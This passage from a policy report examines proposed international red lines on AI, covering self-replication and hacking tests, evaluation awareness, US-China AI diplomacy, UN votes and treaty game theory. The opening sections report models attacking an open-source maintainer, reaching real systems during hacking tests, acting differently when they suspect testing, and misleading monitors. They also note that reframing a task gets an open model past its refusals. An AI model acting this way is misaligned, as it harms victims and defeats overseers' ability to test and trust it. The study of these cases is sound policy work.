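This may not be deception, because the model may not have been trying to mislead anyone, but it could still mislead a regulator. An inspector who asked Mythos 5 whether it would be wrong to attack the maintainer would often get the right answer and learn nothing about what the model was about to do. The Beijing line covers a system that can "consistently" cause such misunderstandings. The evidence does not show that Mythos 5 can do this consistently, mostly because nobody has a good way to measure it.

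### Why a "no" is hard to trust

A successful test proves that a model can do something, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that it can't. GPT-5 failed all 47 of its replication attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 5 percent would do that about 9 percent of the time. Results also depend on the software around the model. Air and colleagues report that runs that failed after the break-in usually did so because a transfer timed out or the model ran out of working memory. They had not tuned their setup for any particular model, as a thief with a few months to spare would.

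Tests also necessarily differ from real-world conditions. Uuk and colleagues found no study whose results they could confidently extend to ordinary use. They add that such a study may be impossible to do responsibly for the most dangerous abilities, because nobody should release a model onto the internet to see whether it can be stopped.

The newest difficulty is that models increasingly recognize tests. In AISI's 100 exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2 percent of runs. Later Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether these models are safer or behave well because they suspect that someone is checking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that by December, a pre-release version of Mythos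 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

Suspicion can also make a model attack more than it otherwise would. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have attacked less if it had believed the victims were real. But Mythos 5 described a real victim as simulated, so a developer should not dismiss an attack just because the model believed the victim was simulated.

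Anthropic has tried to detect, from its models' internals, whether awareness of being tested affects their choices. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked this awareness to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. A treaty inspector would need that estimate, because a model that behaves well only in tests would appear to comply in every test.

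Reading a model's reasoning used to be a way around this problem, because a model that planned to cheat would often write the plan down. AISI reports that models now solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The reasoning can also mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Järviniemi and colleagues relay Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed a similar attack by Mythos 5, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look acceptable.

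### Whether a crossed line is a dead line

Skeptics can argue from these results that a red line on self-replication lost its force some time before May 2026, and that negotiators should not waste effort on it. In their view, a red line has force because nobody has crossed it. Once a model crosses it and nothing happens, governments learn that they can live with the result, and companies have products to defend. A ban would then require companies to withdraw those products, which is impossible for weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

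Companies weakened or dropped their rules on autonomous replication as models got better at it, which is what the skeptics would predict. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. The companies may have had good reasons, since a model that can copy itself but cannot do much damage afterwards is mainly a nuisance.

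However, the same argument would have ruled out the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which states agreed to after several of them had built some. Governments could destroy those stockpiles, but they cannot recall a downloaded AI model. The argument is therefore strongest against lines on what open models can do, and much weaker against lines on what developers and states do next.

One reply is to forbid unauthorized actions instead of capabilities. For example, a rule might prohibit AI systems from copying themselves to a computer, or breaking into it, without the owner's consent. This would allow the replication experiment, because the researchers controlled all the machines, but prohibit Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project. The computer's owner must consent because, if the consent of the AI's user were enough, a criminal could authorize his own worm. The rule also depends less on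 tests, so a model would gain little by recognizing that it is being tested.

A rule that is broken only when a system acts gives no advance warning, and even then the developer may not notice the violation. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during hacking tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August the company discovered transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Few developers are likely to search this thoroughly for their own violations.

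Another reply is to accept that the capability exists and require safeguards as soon as it appears. This is close to what the leading companies already do, and it lets defenders keep tools such as Mythos. But it turns the red line back into a managed risk, and someone has to decide when the capability appeared, which METR and Anthropic could not agree on. This approach mostly fails for open-weight models. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62 percent of the time in the first replication test, but reframing the task as a contest or a safety evaluation could get around the refusals, and anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse. The only dependable safeguard is to decide before release not to publish the weights.

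Negotiators could also set the lines ahead of current systems. The limits of the replication experiment suggest one such line, which might forbid a model that can find a suitable server by itself, get past ordinary commercial defenses and keep a copy running there for a month. No published result shows a model doing all of that, so no government would have to withdraw anything. But this line would do nothing about models like Mythos 5, and it may not stay ahead for long. Claude's success rate in the easy version of the experiment rose from 6 to 81 percent between models released nine months apart, which is less time than most treaties take to negotiate. Such a line also relies most heavily on tests, which are becoming less reliable.

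The replies suit different lines. Models that can replicate themselves and hack are already publicly available, so the most useful reply there seems to be a ban on doing either without authorization, combined with a duty to withhold the weights of any model that passes an agreed test. That duty would come too late for Qwen3.6-27B but not for its successors. Self-improvement is the best candidate for a line set in advance, because AI still works alongside human researchers and governments could name the decisions that people must keep making. They would have to do so soon. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year.

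## What states have agreed and refused so far

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, only five delegations did. Despite this interest, no treaty forbids an AI capability, and the closest that the United States and China have come to a shared red line is a sentence from 2024 about nuclear weapons.

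### Remarks, statements, commitments and treaties

A president who tells an interviewer that AI should never launch nuclear weapons has made a leader's remark. The president may mean it, but can say the opposite a week later without breaking any agreement. If a rival president accepts the same sentence and both governments publish it, they have made a joint statement, and each can quote the other's exact words. In a political commitment, governments promise to do something, such as staffing an office to answer messages at any hour, but no court can enforce the promise. A treaty binds states under international law, usually after each has ratified it at home.

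News reports often use "agreed" for all four, which makes weak steps look stronger than they are. A president's remark can still be useful, because officials who hear it know they are allowed to negotiate on the subject.

One treaty specifically on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in 2024. The treaty does not list forbidden uses and leaves each party to assess whether some uses need a ban. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, none of them from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. China therefore had no part in writing it.

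### The United States and China

After a meeting, each government usually publishes its own account, called a readout. Comparing the readouts is the simplest way to find out how much the two sides agreed on.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised concerns about China's misuse of AI | Objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI | None; no shared text |
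| Lima, November 2024 | Maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same | Joint statement |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors | Talks on AI, with no subject given | Political commitment to meet |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" | Political commitment |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans "involved" in military decisions | AI "always remains under human control" | Leaders' remarks |

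The Geneva delegations had arrived with different agendas, and no second round followed while Joe Biden was president.

The Lima statement six months later was much narrower, which probably helped. Neither government had to change anything it was known to be doing. Both governments published the same sentence, but the presidents did not sign a common document. The governments did not explain what counts as control, and the sentence does not cover conventional weapons or the computers that warn of an attack. They also did not arrange any way to check compliance. A later president can drop the statement without formally withdrawing from anything.

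In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to resume official talks on AI. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, one contributor counted the start of "institution-building" among the summit's profound achievements. That seems to overstate an agreement to hold meetings, although an agreement on the incident channel followed a little over four months later. The same contributor described six months of gradual de-escalation, in which the United States eased some controls on AI chips and China suspended its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. The AI talks may have depended on this truce as much as on any shared fear of AI.

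Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York in September. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). They had already discussed AI in Geneva, so the ministry presumably meant the first dialogue under the arrangement made in May. Bessent and He also lead their countries' trade negotiations, which gives the AI talks access to both presidents but also makes it easy for either side to trade a promise about AI for a concession on tariffs or chips.

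Bessent said that the United States had proposed a mechanism for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. But on the morning of the Washington summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg thinks this suited both men, because Xi could appear responsible while Trump claimed Chinese support for leaving AI alone. Xi did not commit China to any specific limit, so his statement did not directly contradict Trump's claim.

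### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC what they had agreed about military AI. His words, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contain at least three different rules:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
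- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

Destroying a single truck is a military decision, so the first rule would require a person to take part when a drone finds and destroys one. The other two would allow the drone to act alone unless destroying one truck counts as a major action. The third covers only the launch of an operation, so a general could approve an offensive and leave every later decision to machines. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" promised in Lima, because an officer who only glances at a list of targets is still involved.

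The Chinese readout includes none of these rules. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account reports that the presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but it does not mention military decisions. It would have been an obvious place for Beijing to publicize a military agreement on AI if it had wanted to.

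The only public evidence that Xi agreed is one American minister's description of what he and Trump said. Xi may still have agreed in conversation, since governments leave things out of readouts for many reasons and China has long supported human control in general terms. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The reported agreement is best treated as a second-hand account of a leaders' remark.

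Some headlines from Shenzhen announced an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to an interview Trump gave to NBC that day. He said that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but "didn't get into the definition", so they had not agreed to create any. BigGo Finance converts its dollar figures into yen, so its English may be a translation from Japanese and the quotations may not be exact. The phrase does not appear in Xinhua's account. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also said that day that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI.

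The AI dialogue was due to meet again in November, but the New York session is the only one confirmed. There is no mention of a second session in Xinhua's readout or Bessent's reported remarks, though the officials may have met privately. BigGo Finance does give a date, November 13, for the first meeting of the two countries' new trade body.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. To turn Bessent's remarks into a joint statement, the two governments would only need to publish the same sentence about military decisions, as they did about nuclear weapons in Lima.

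### The Security Council and global rules

On September 23, 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting. It justified bringing a commercial technology before a body responsible for peace and security by arguing that AI makes expertise in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons available to many more people. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, the Center on International Cooperation reported.

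Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that two company heads and a scientist asked governments for more rules. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what AI systems can do, fast reporting, and secure channels for sharing information about threats. He also said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe. That would be close to a development line if governments enforced it, but Altman presented it as a principle for companies.

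Only Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a specific prohibition. He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States could then build systems to evaluate frontier models and verify one another's promises. The ban would require almost nothing new of law-abiding governments, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids them to develop such weapons by any means. It would be a sensible first step, but agreement on it would be weak evidence that states would accept a red line that restrains their own companies.

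Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had hacked in July, disagreed about the main danger. He feared that a few companies and countries would hold all the powerful AI, and proposed mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents do. He had a practical reason to defend open models. When his staff tried to use closed American models against the July intrusion, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model, Roytburg reports. A red line against publishing the weights of capable models could take that option away from the next victim. Roytburg adds that the testing rules Altman and Amodei want would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet.

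The American government rejected the idea of global rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he added, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

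These words rule out less than they seem to. In the same week, Bessent proposed an incident mechanism to China, and by November he was praising a limit on military AI. The administration appears to object mainly to international institutions with authority over American companies, and is more willing to make narrow deals with Beijing. That leaves some room for the two governments to agree on a red line for how AI is used. A red line on what AI models are capable of would be much harder to agree on, because somebody outside the United States would want to test American models.

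Xi talks about human control at nearly every meeting, but China has also started its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Beijing presents the body to developing countries as a way of sharing AI, so members may care more about access to the technology than about prohibitions. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that the top priority was to "retain human judgment and control", but also that safety measures must not turn into "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as criticism of American controls on chip exports.

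Other governments also linked control of AI to access to it. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil told the General Assembly that a handful of companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries", and that failing to regulate them would be "an unforgivable historical omission". President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted every region to be able to audit AI models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", but said France would also join the race to build them. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more worried that the benefits would be shared unevenly.

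The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was unusual in asking for "red lines" by name. On September 7 he called on governments that host AI companies, or take part in their supply chains, to agree on common limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Türk can write to companies and embarrass governments, but he cannot bind either.

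### The Second Committee vote

In late November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. These are UN figures, reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, gives 42 abstentions.

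The draft would have the General Assembly affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss how AI can help development. It would also support two existing UN bodies: the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments. One passage calls for respecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The 13-point text contains no red lines and leaves out military uses.

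The United States objected that the draft favored particular technologies and approaches. On behalf of the European Union, Ireland complained that the text broke with an earlier commitment. It also accused the sponsors of trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed the issue there. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote proved the text lacked consensus. In the reported statements, none of these governments objected to the principle of limiting AI.

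The sponsors may have mattered as much as the text. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua joined Russia in proposing the resolution. Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat, said its supporters wanted a digital future without "диктата" (dictation) from certain countries and corporations, and that AI should not be the monopoly of selected states or companies (Алешин, 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*). Western governments had little reason to give Russia a diplomatic victory on those terms. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted one AI resolution led by the United States and another led by China, both without a vote.

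Developing countries did not vote as a bloc. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules. Mexico voted in favor, but wanted the sponsors to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Global Dialogue. That objection applies to red lines too, since a government that can't afford to send experts to the talks will have little influence on how the lines are defined.

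The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. Even if it passes, it will be a recommendation that binds nobody.

### Promises made at summits

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries, including the United States but not China, and the European Union agreed to work out together when a model's risks become severe. Companies at the summit promised to set their own thresholds. The governments hoped to have results by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris declaration set no thresholds for severe risk, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

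On November 23, 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also called for credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

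Guterres's target falls almost a year after the Global Call's deadline and does not require red lines. A framework for managing risks could include them, but governments could also meet the target with only shared advice on testing. Guterres's term ends on December 31, 2026, so he will not be in office to press governments to meet it.

Prime Minister Mia Mottley, who hosted the summit, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She reported that participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. But the summit's formal text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of chips to give countries without large data centers a basic level of computing power. Many of these governments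 need AI capacity most, and a discussion of AI safety that offered only prohibitions would not address that need.

A week later, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

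If governments adopt it, the compact will probably be a political commitment. Its promise of human control resembles a red line, but negotiators would still have to decide which decisions a person must make. The G20 is a promising place to negotiate it because its members include the United States, China, the EU, Russia, India and Brazil. But the G20 works by consensus, so an American government that rejects global governance could block the text or insist on vague wording. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI, so Britain could end up with neither if the G20 talks stall.

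### Autonomous weapons

States have discussed a possible red line on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's intervention, for much longer than any other. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for a new treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but the Geneva talks have not produced one.

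In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that encouraged further work on the subject. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single military power can block what those 166 states want. They could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

Definitions have also allowed governments to support a ban in principle while protecting their own weapons. In 2018 China proposed a definition that covered only weapons that combined several features, including being impossible to stop after launch and being able to learn to exceed human expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each attack.

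Bessent's first version of the Shenzhen understanding, with humans involved in "any military decisions", would therefore go well beyond what either country had accepted. His versions limited to major operations would restrain the two countries much less, but they are easier to reconcile with both countries' policies, so they are probably closer to what Trump and Xi meant.

### The rules of twenty middle powers

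If the United States and China cannot agree, other governments might write red lines into their own laws and later combine them into a treaty. Schwab and colleagues looked for such laws in 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. They counted individual provisions as of July 30, 2026, so one law can appear many times. They also included guidance, national strategies and unpassed bills.

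| What the provision prohibits | Number | Share in binding law |
|---|---|---|
| A use of AI | 90 | About half |
| A capability of an AI system | 24 | A fifth |
| An outcome | 13 | Not given |

These rules correspond poorly to the red lines on AI capabilities in the Beijing statement. None of the 127 prohibitions specifies a capability level above which it applies. Only one concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. Most of the binding ones deal with manipulation, children's safety or human rights, where legislators could extend existing laws. Of the 24 prohibitions on capabilities, ten come from the United Arab Emirates, six from Australia and three from India, so these 24 are weak evidence of what most governments would accept.

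When several governments address the same danger, their approaches are incompatible. To prevent loss of control, Emirati ethics documents require that AI not hurt or deceive people on its own. The Australian state of New South Wales has a framework for government agencies that covers limits on self-replication and immediate shutdown switches. Indian guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions. The EU's code of practice for developers includes a duty not to proceed in some circumstances. A negotiator could not average these into one rule, because each applies to different people at a different moment.

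Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 percent also do not specify who would detect a violation. The share is higher among absolute bans, where 27 of 39 include no way to detect a breach. Many of those bans are in criminal laws, which depend on complaints and ordinary police work. Although a victim can report a faked nude photograph, nobody is likely to report that a model in a data center has become able to copy itself.

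The survey excluded military and national security rules, so it may have missed restrictions on dangerous capabilities there. It also counted a sentence in an ethics charter the same as an article in the EU's AI Act. But neither problem could easily hide a large body of red lines on capabilities, because developers must be able to read the rules they have to obey.

Anton Leicht, whose argument the survey set out to test, thinks middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier developers and concentrate on how people use AI at home. He argues that no international instrument can bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. The survey partly supports him, since most of these states' binding rules cover the use of AI. Schwab and colleagues reply that governments can fix many gaps at home without waiting for a treaty. Eleven of the jurisdictions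 already have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Other governments could change their laws to give their evaluators that power, though the evaluators would still need a foreign company to let them test its model.

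## Why rival states would or would not accept a prohibition

Governments readily endorse human control of AI in general, but a specific limit has to be worth its cost to each of them. The case for accepting one rests on five premises:

1. The harm would fall on every party, including the one that caused it.
2. Negotiators can define the line.
3. Giving up the capability costs a state less than facing it in other countries' hands.
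4. The parties can detect breaches.
5. Enough states join.

### Shared harm and clear definitions

An engineered pandemic is the easiest harm for rival states to recognize as shared, because the virus would cross borders. McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, is very skeptical of an agreement. But he accepts in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that a biological weapon built with an AI model's help could be catastrophic for both countries.

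*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI far more capable than people at every mental task would plausibly cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. If this is right, the people of the country that built it first would die along with everyone else.

But governments act on the dangers they believe in, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to stop. McGuire thinks that China's leaders worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists with AI. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first hotline agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and that China has never had such a scare. The AI escapes of 2026 were far milder, but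 they changed some minds. After several of them, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development (Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*), though none of the three can commit a government.

Some harms fall on only one side. If AI helps one army find targets faster, it benefits that army and harms its opponent.

A vague definition weakens an agreement even if everyone fears the same thing. A state can approach or cross a vague line and still claim to have complied, and its rivals will hesitate to punish a breach they cannot prove. Scher and colleagues would therefore limit the computing power used in training, which inspectors can count. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

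### What a state gives up

A ban on a dangerous capability looks attractive to a government if it thinks that both it and its rival would otherwise have the capability, but much less attractive if it thinks it could be the only one to have it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assigns illustrative payoffs to two countries deciding whether to pause frontier AI. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other pauses, the country that advances gets 3.2 and the country that pauses gets 0.6. Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. But a country that was confident of winning might not prefer the joint pause.

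The United States would also be giving up the chance to extend its lead, and China the chance to catch up. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

### When cheating pays

Suppose that a state gets zero for keeping an agreement. If it cheats and nobody notices, it gains g. If the others catch it, which happens with probability p, it loses L. Its average return from cheating is (1 − p)g − pL, so it does better to comply when

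p > g / (g + L).

| Gain from an undetected breach (g) | Loss if caught (L) | Chance of detection above which the state complies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 100 | 40 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 96% |
| 100 | 400 | 20% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure g or L for a real government. Still, they show why inspections that are good enough for one agreement may be useless for another.

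There are good reasons to think g is very large for the most advanced AI. A hidden stock of shells might win a battle, but a lead in AI could improve a country's weapons, hacking and economy at the same time, and the lead could grow because AI helps to build better AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) relays the claim that one country might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way in every field indefinitely, perhaps even against rivals with nuclear weapons.

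A decisive lead would also make L smaller, because the other countries could no longer do much to punish a country that cheated, so they would have to find the breach early and act on it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of inspection and enforcement methods, leaves open what should happen after inspectors find something. *The Closing Window* (2026) acknowledges that leaders may be unwilling to use force against a violator, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would probably be worried enough to enforce the rule. That is plausible for the leaders who sign, but their successors may be less frightened, especially if the agreement has worked and nothing terrible has happened.

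But if a government believes it could not control superintelligence, g is negative and the government will comply even if nobody is watching. So evidence about loss of control could strengthen an agreement as much as better inspections would.

Gan's payoffs fit the same formula. The gain from cheating is 0.7 and the loss from getting caught is 1.5, so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. That loss comes only from the race resuming, not from sanctions. With these payoffs, verification doesn't have to be nearly perfect to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, which is a serious risk if one success is decisive.

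Gan also finds that deterrence gets harder as a pause continues, because both countries keep adding chips. In the example, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader if it cheats on the first day. After two years of compliance, it needs only 5.7 months, so inspectors have less than half as long to detect the cheating. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this period to about 32 months. Gan's monitoring cost does not include the exposure of secrets during inspections, which may matter more to a military.

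### How fear can undo a deal

Two states can fail to keep an agreement that both want. If g = 10 and L = 40 again, and the chance of detection is 50 percent, a state that cheats on an honest rival loses 15 on average, so neither state wants to do it.

Now suppose that a state loses nothing if both sides comply, 15 if it alone cheats, 30 if both cheat, and 100 if it complies while its rival cheats. If it thinks the rival is cheating with probability q, it expects to lose 100q by complying and 15(1 − q) + 30q by cheating. Cheating becomes the better choice once q passes 15/85, or about 18 percent, so a one-in-five suspicion is enough to end the agreement.

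Each government also knows that the other is making this calculation. Washington might cheat even if it does not believe that Beijing wants to, because it fears that Beijing suspects Washington. Gan relates this to the security dilemma, in which one country tries to protect itself and provokes a response that leaves both worse off. In Gan's model, racing remains a stable outcome even when monitoring is good enough to support a pause, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

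Negotiators can reduce the fear that a rival will defect first by making a head start less valuable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much each would improve the first defector's chance of winning the AI race. An agreement that left huge clusters of chips ready to start training overnight would do badly on this test.

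Better detection also helps, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a rational cheat will look for the weakest part of the inspection system. Strong safeguards therefore add little if another safeguard is easy to avoid.

### What three treaties show

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for a narrow red line on use. It forbids states to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. Scher and colleagues point out that it does not prohibit testing such a weapon or making one by accident. Armies kept the lasers they use for aiming and measuring distance, and blinding individual soldiers rarely wins a war, so g was small. The ban shows that states can give up a weapon before it becomes common, but it is weak evidence that they would give up something their armies and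 economies badly want.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has 189 parties, has no inspection system, so the chance of detecting a violation was low from the start. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret program, a violation that Russian President Boris Yeltsin later admitted. Both governments had accepted the same text and faced the same weak detection, but they valued the weapons differently. A ban on AI-designed pathogens could have the same problem, since a government might sincerely want to keep them from terrorists while working on them itself.

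The convention has been useful even so. It made biological weapons illegitimate, and no state has withdrawn. But the United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violating it, Russia accuses the United States, and without inspections nobody can settle these disputes.

Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Companies could develop substitutes, richer countries helped poorer ones pay for them, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Each new member therefore made it more costly for the others to refuse. Members of an AI agreement might similarly sell advanced chips only to one another. But they would not have an equivalent substitute, because a weaker AI model can't replace a stronger one the way a new coolant can replace an old one in a refrigerator.

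Timing was also easier with ozone. An earlier treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, committed states to research but set no binding limits on emissions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that AI develops too fast for states to begin with research alone, so restrictions would have to come first and the detailed conditions for lifting them later.

### Two proposed agreements

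Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

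The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable or easier to train. This is probably its least popular provision, but the limit on training would not last without it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a secret project would need only a ninth as much computing power after two years.

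The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that can act only if both agree. This would probably help persuade them to join, but it is a serious flaw because inspecting a suspicious site requires the council's consent, so either country could veto an inspection of its own data center. A worried rival would then be left with the dangerous options that the draft calls "Protective Actions". Any party with credible evidence may take them, they include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. A nuclear power would probably not keep that promise after a strike on its own territory. If the threat of a strike isn't credible, it adds little to L.

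Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, a country may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still be attacked if it resumes dangerous work. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They wanted AI development to stop before AI could do much AI research, because controlling how people use existing models requires more intrusive inspections. METR estimated that by October 2026 AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress substantially, so a treaty that left current models running would be riskier now than when Scher and colleagues proposed it.

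Finke's July 2026 paper concentrates on how a limit would end. It assumes that China and NATO members agree to cap the computing power used to train AI. They then have five years to set up an organization that proposes conditions for raising the cap, covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If they can't agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

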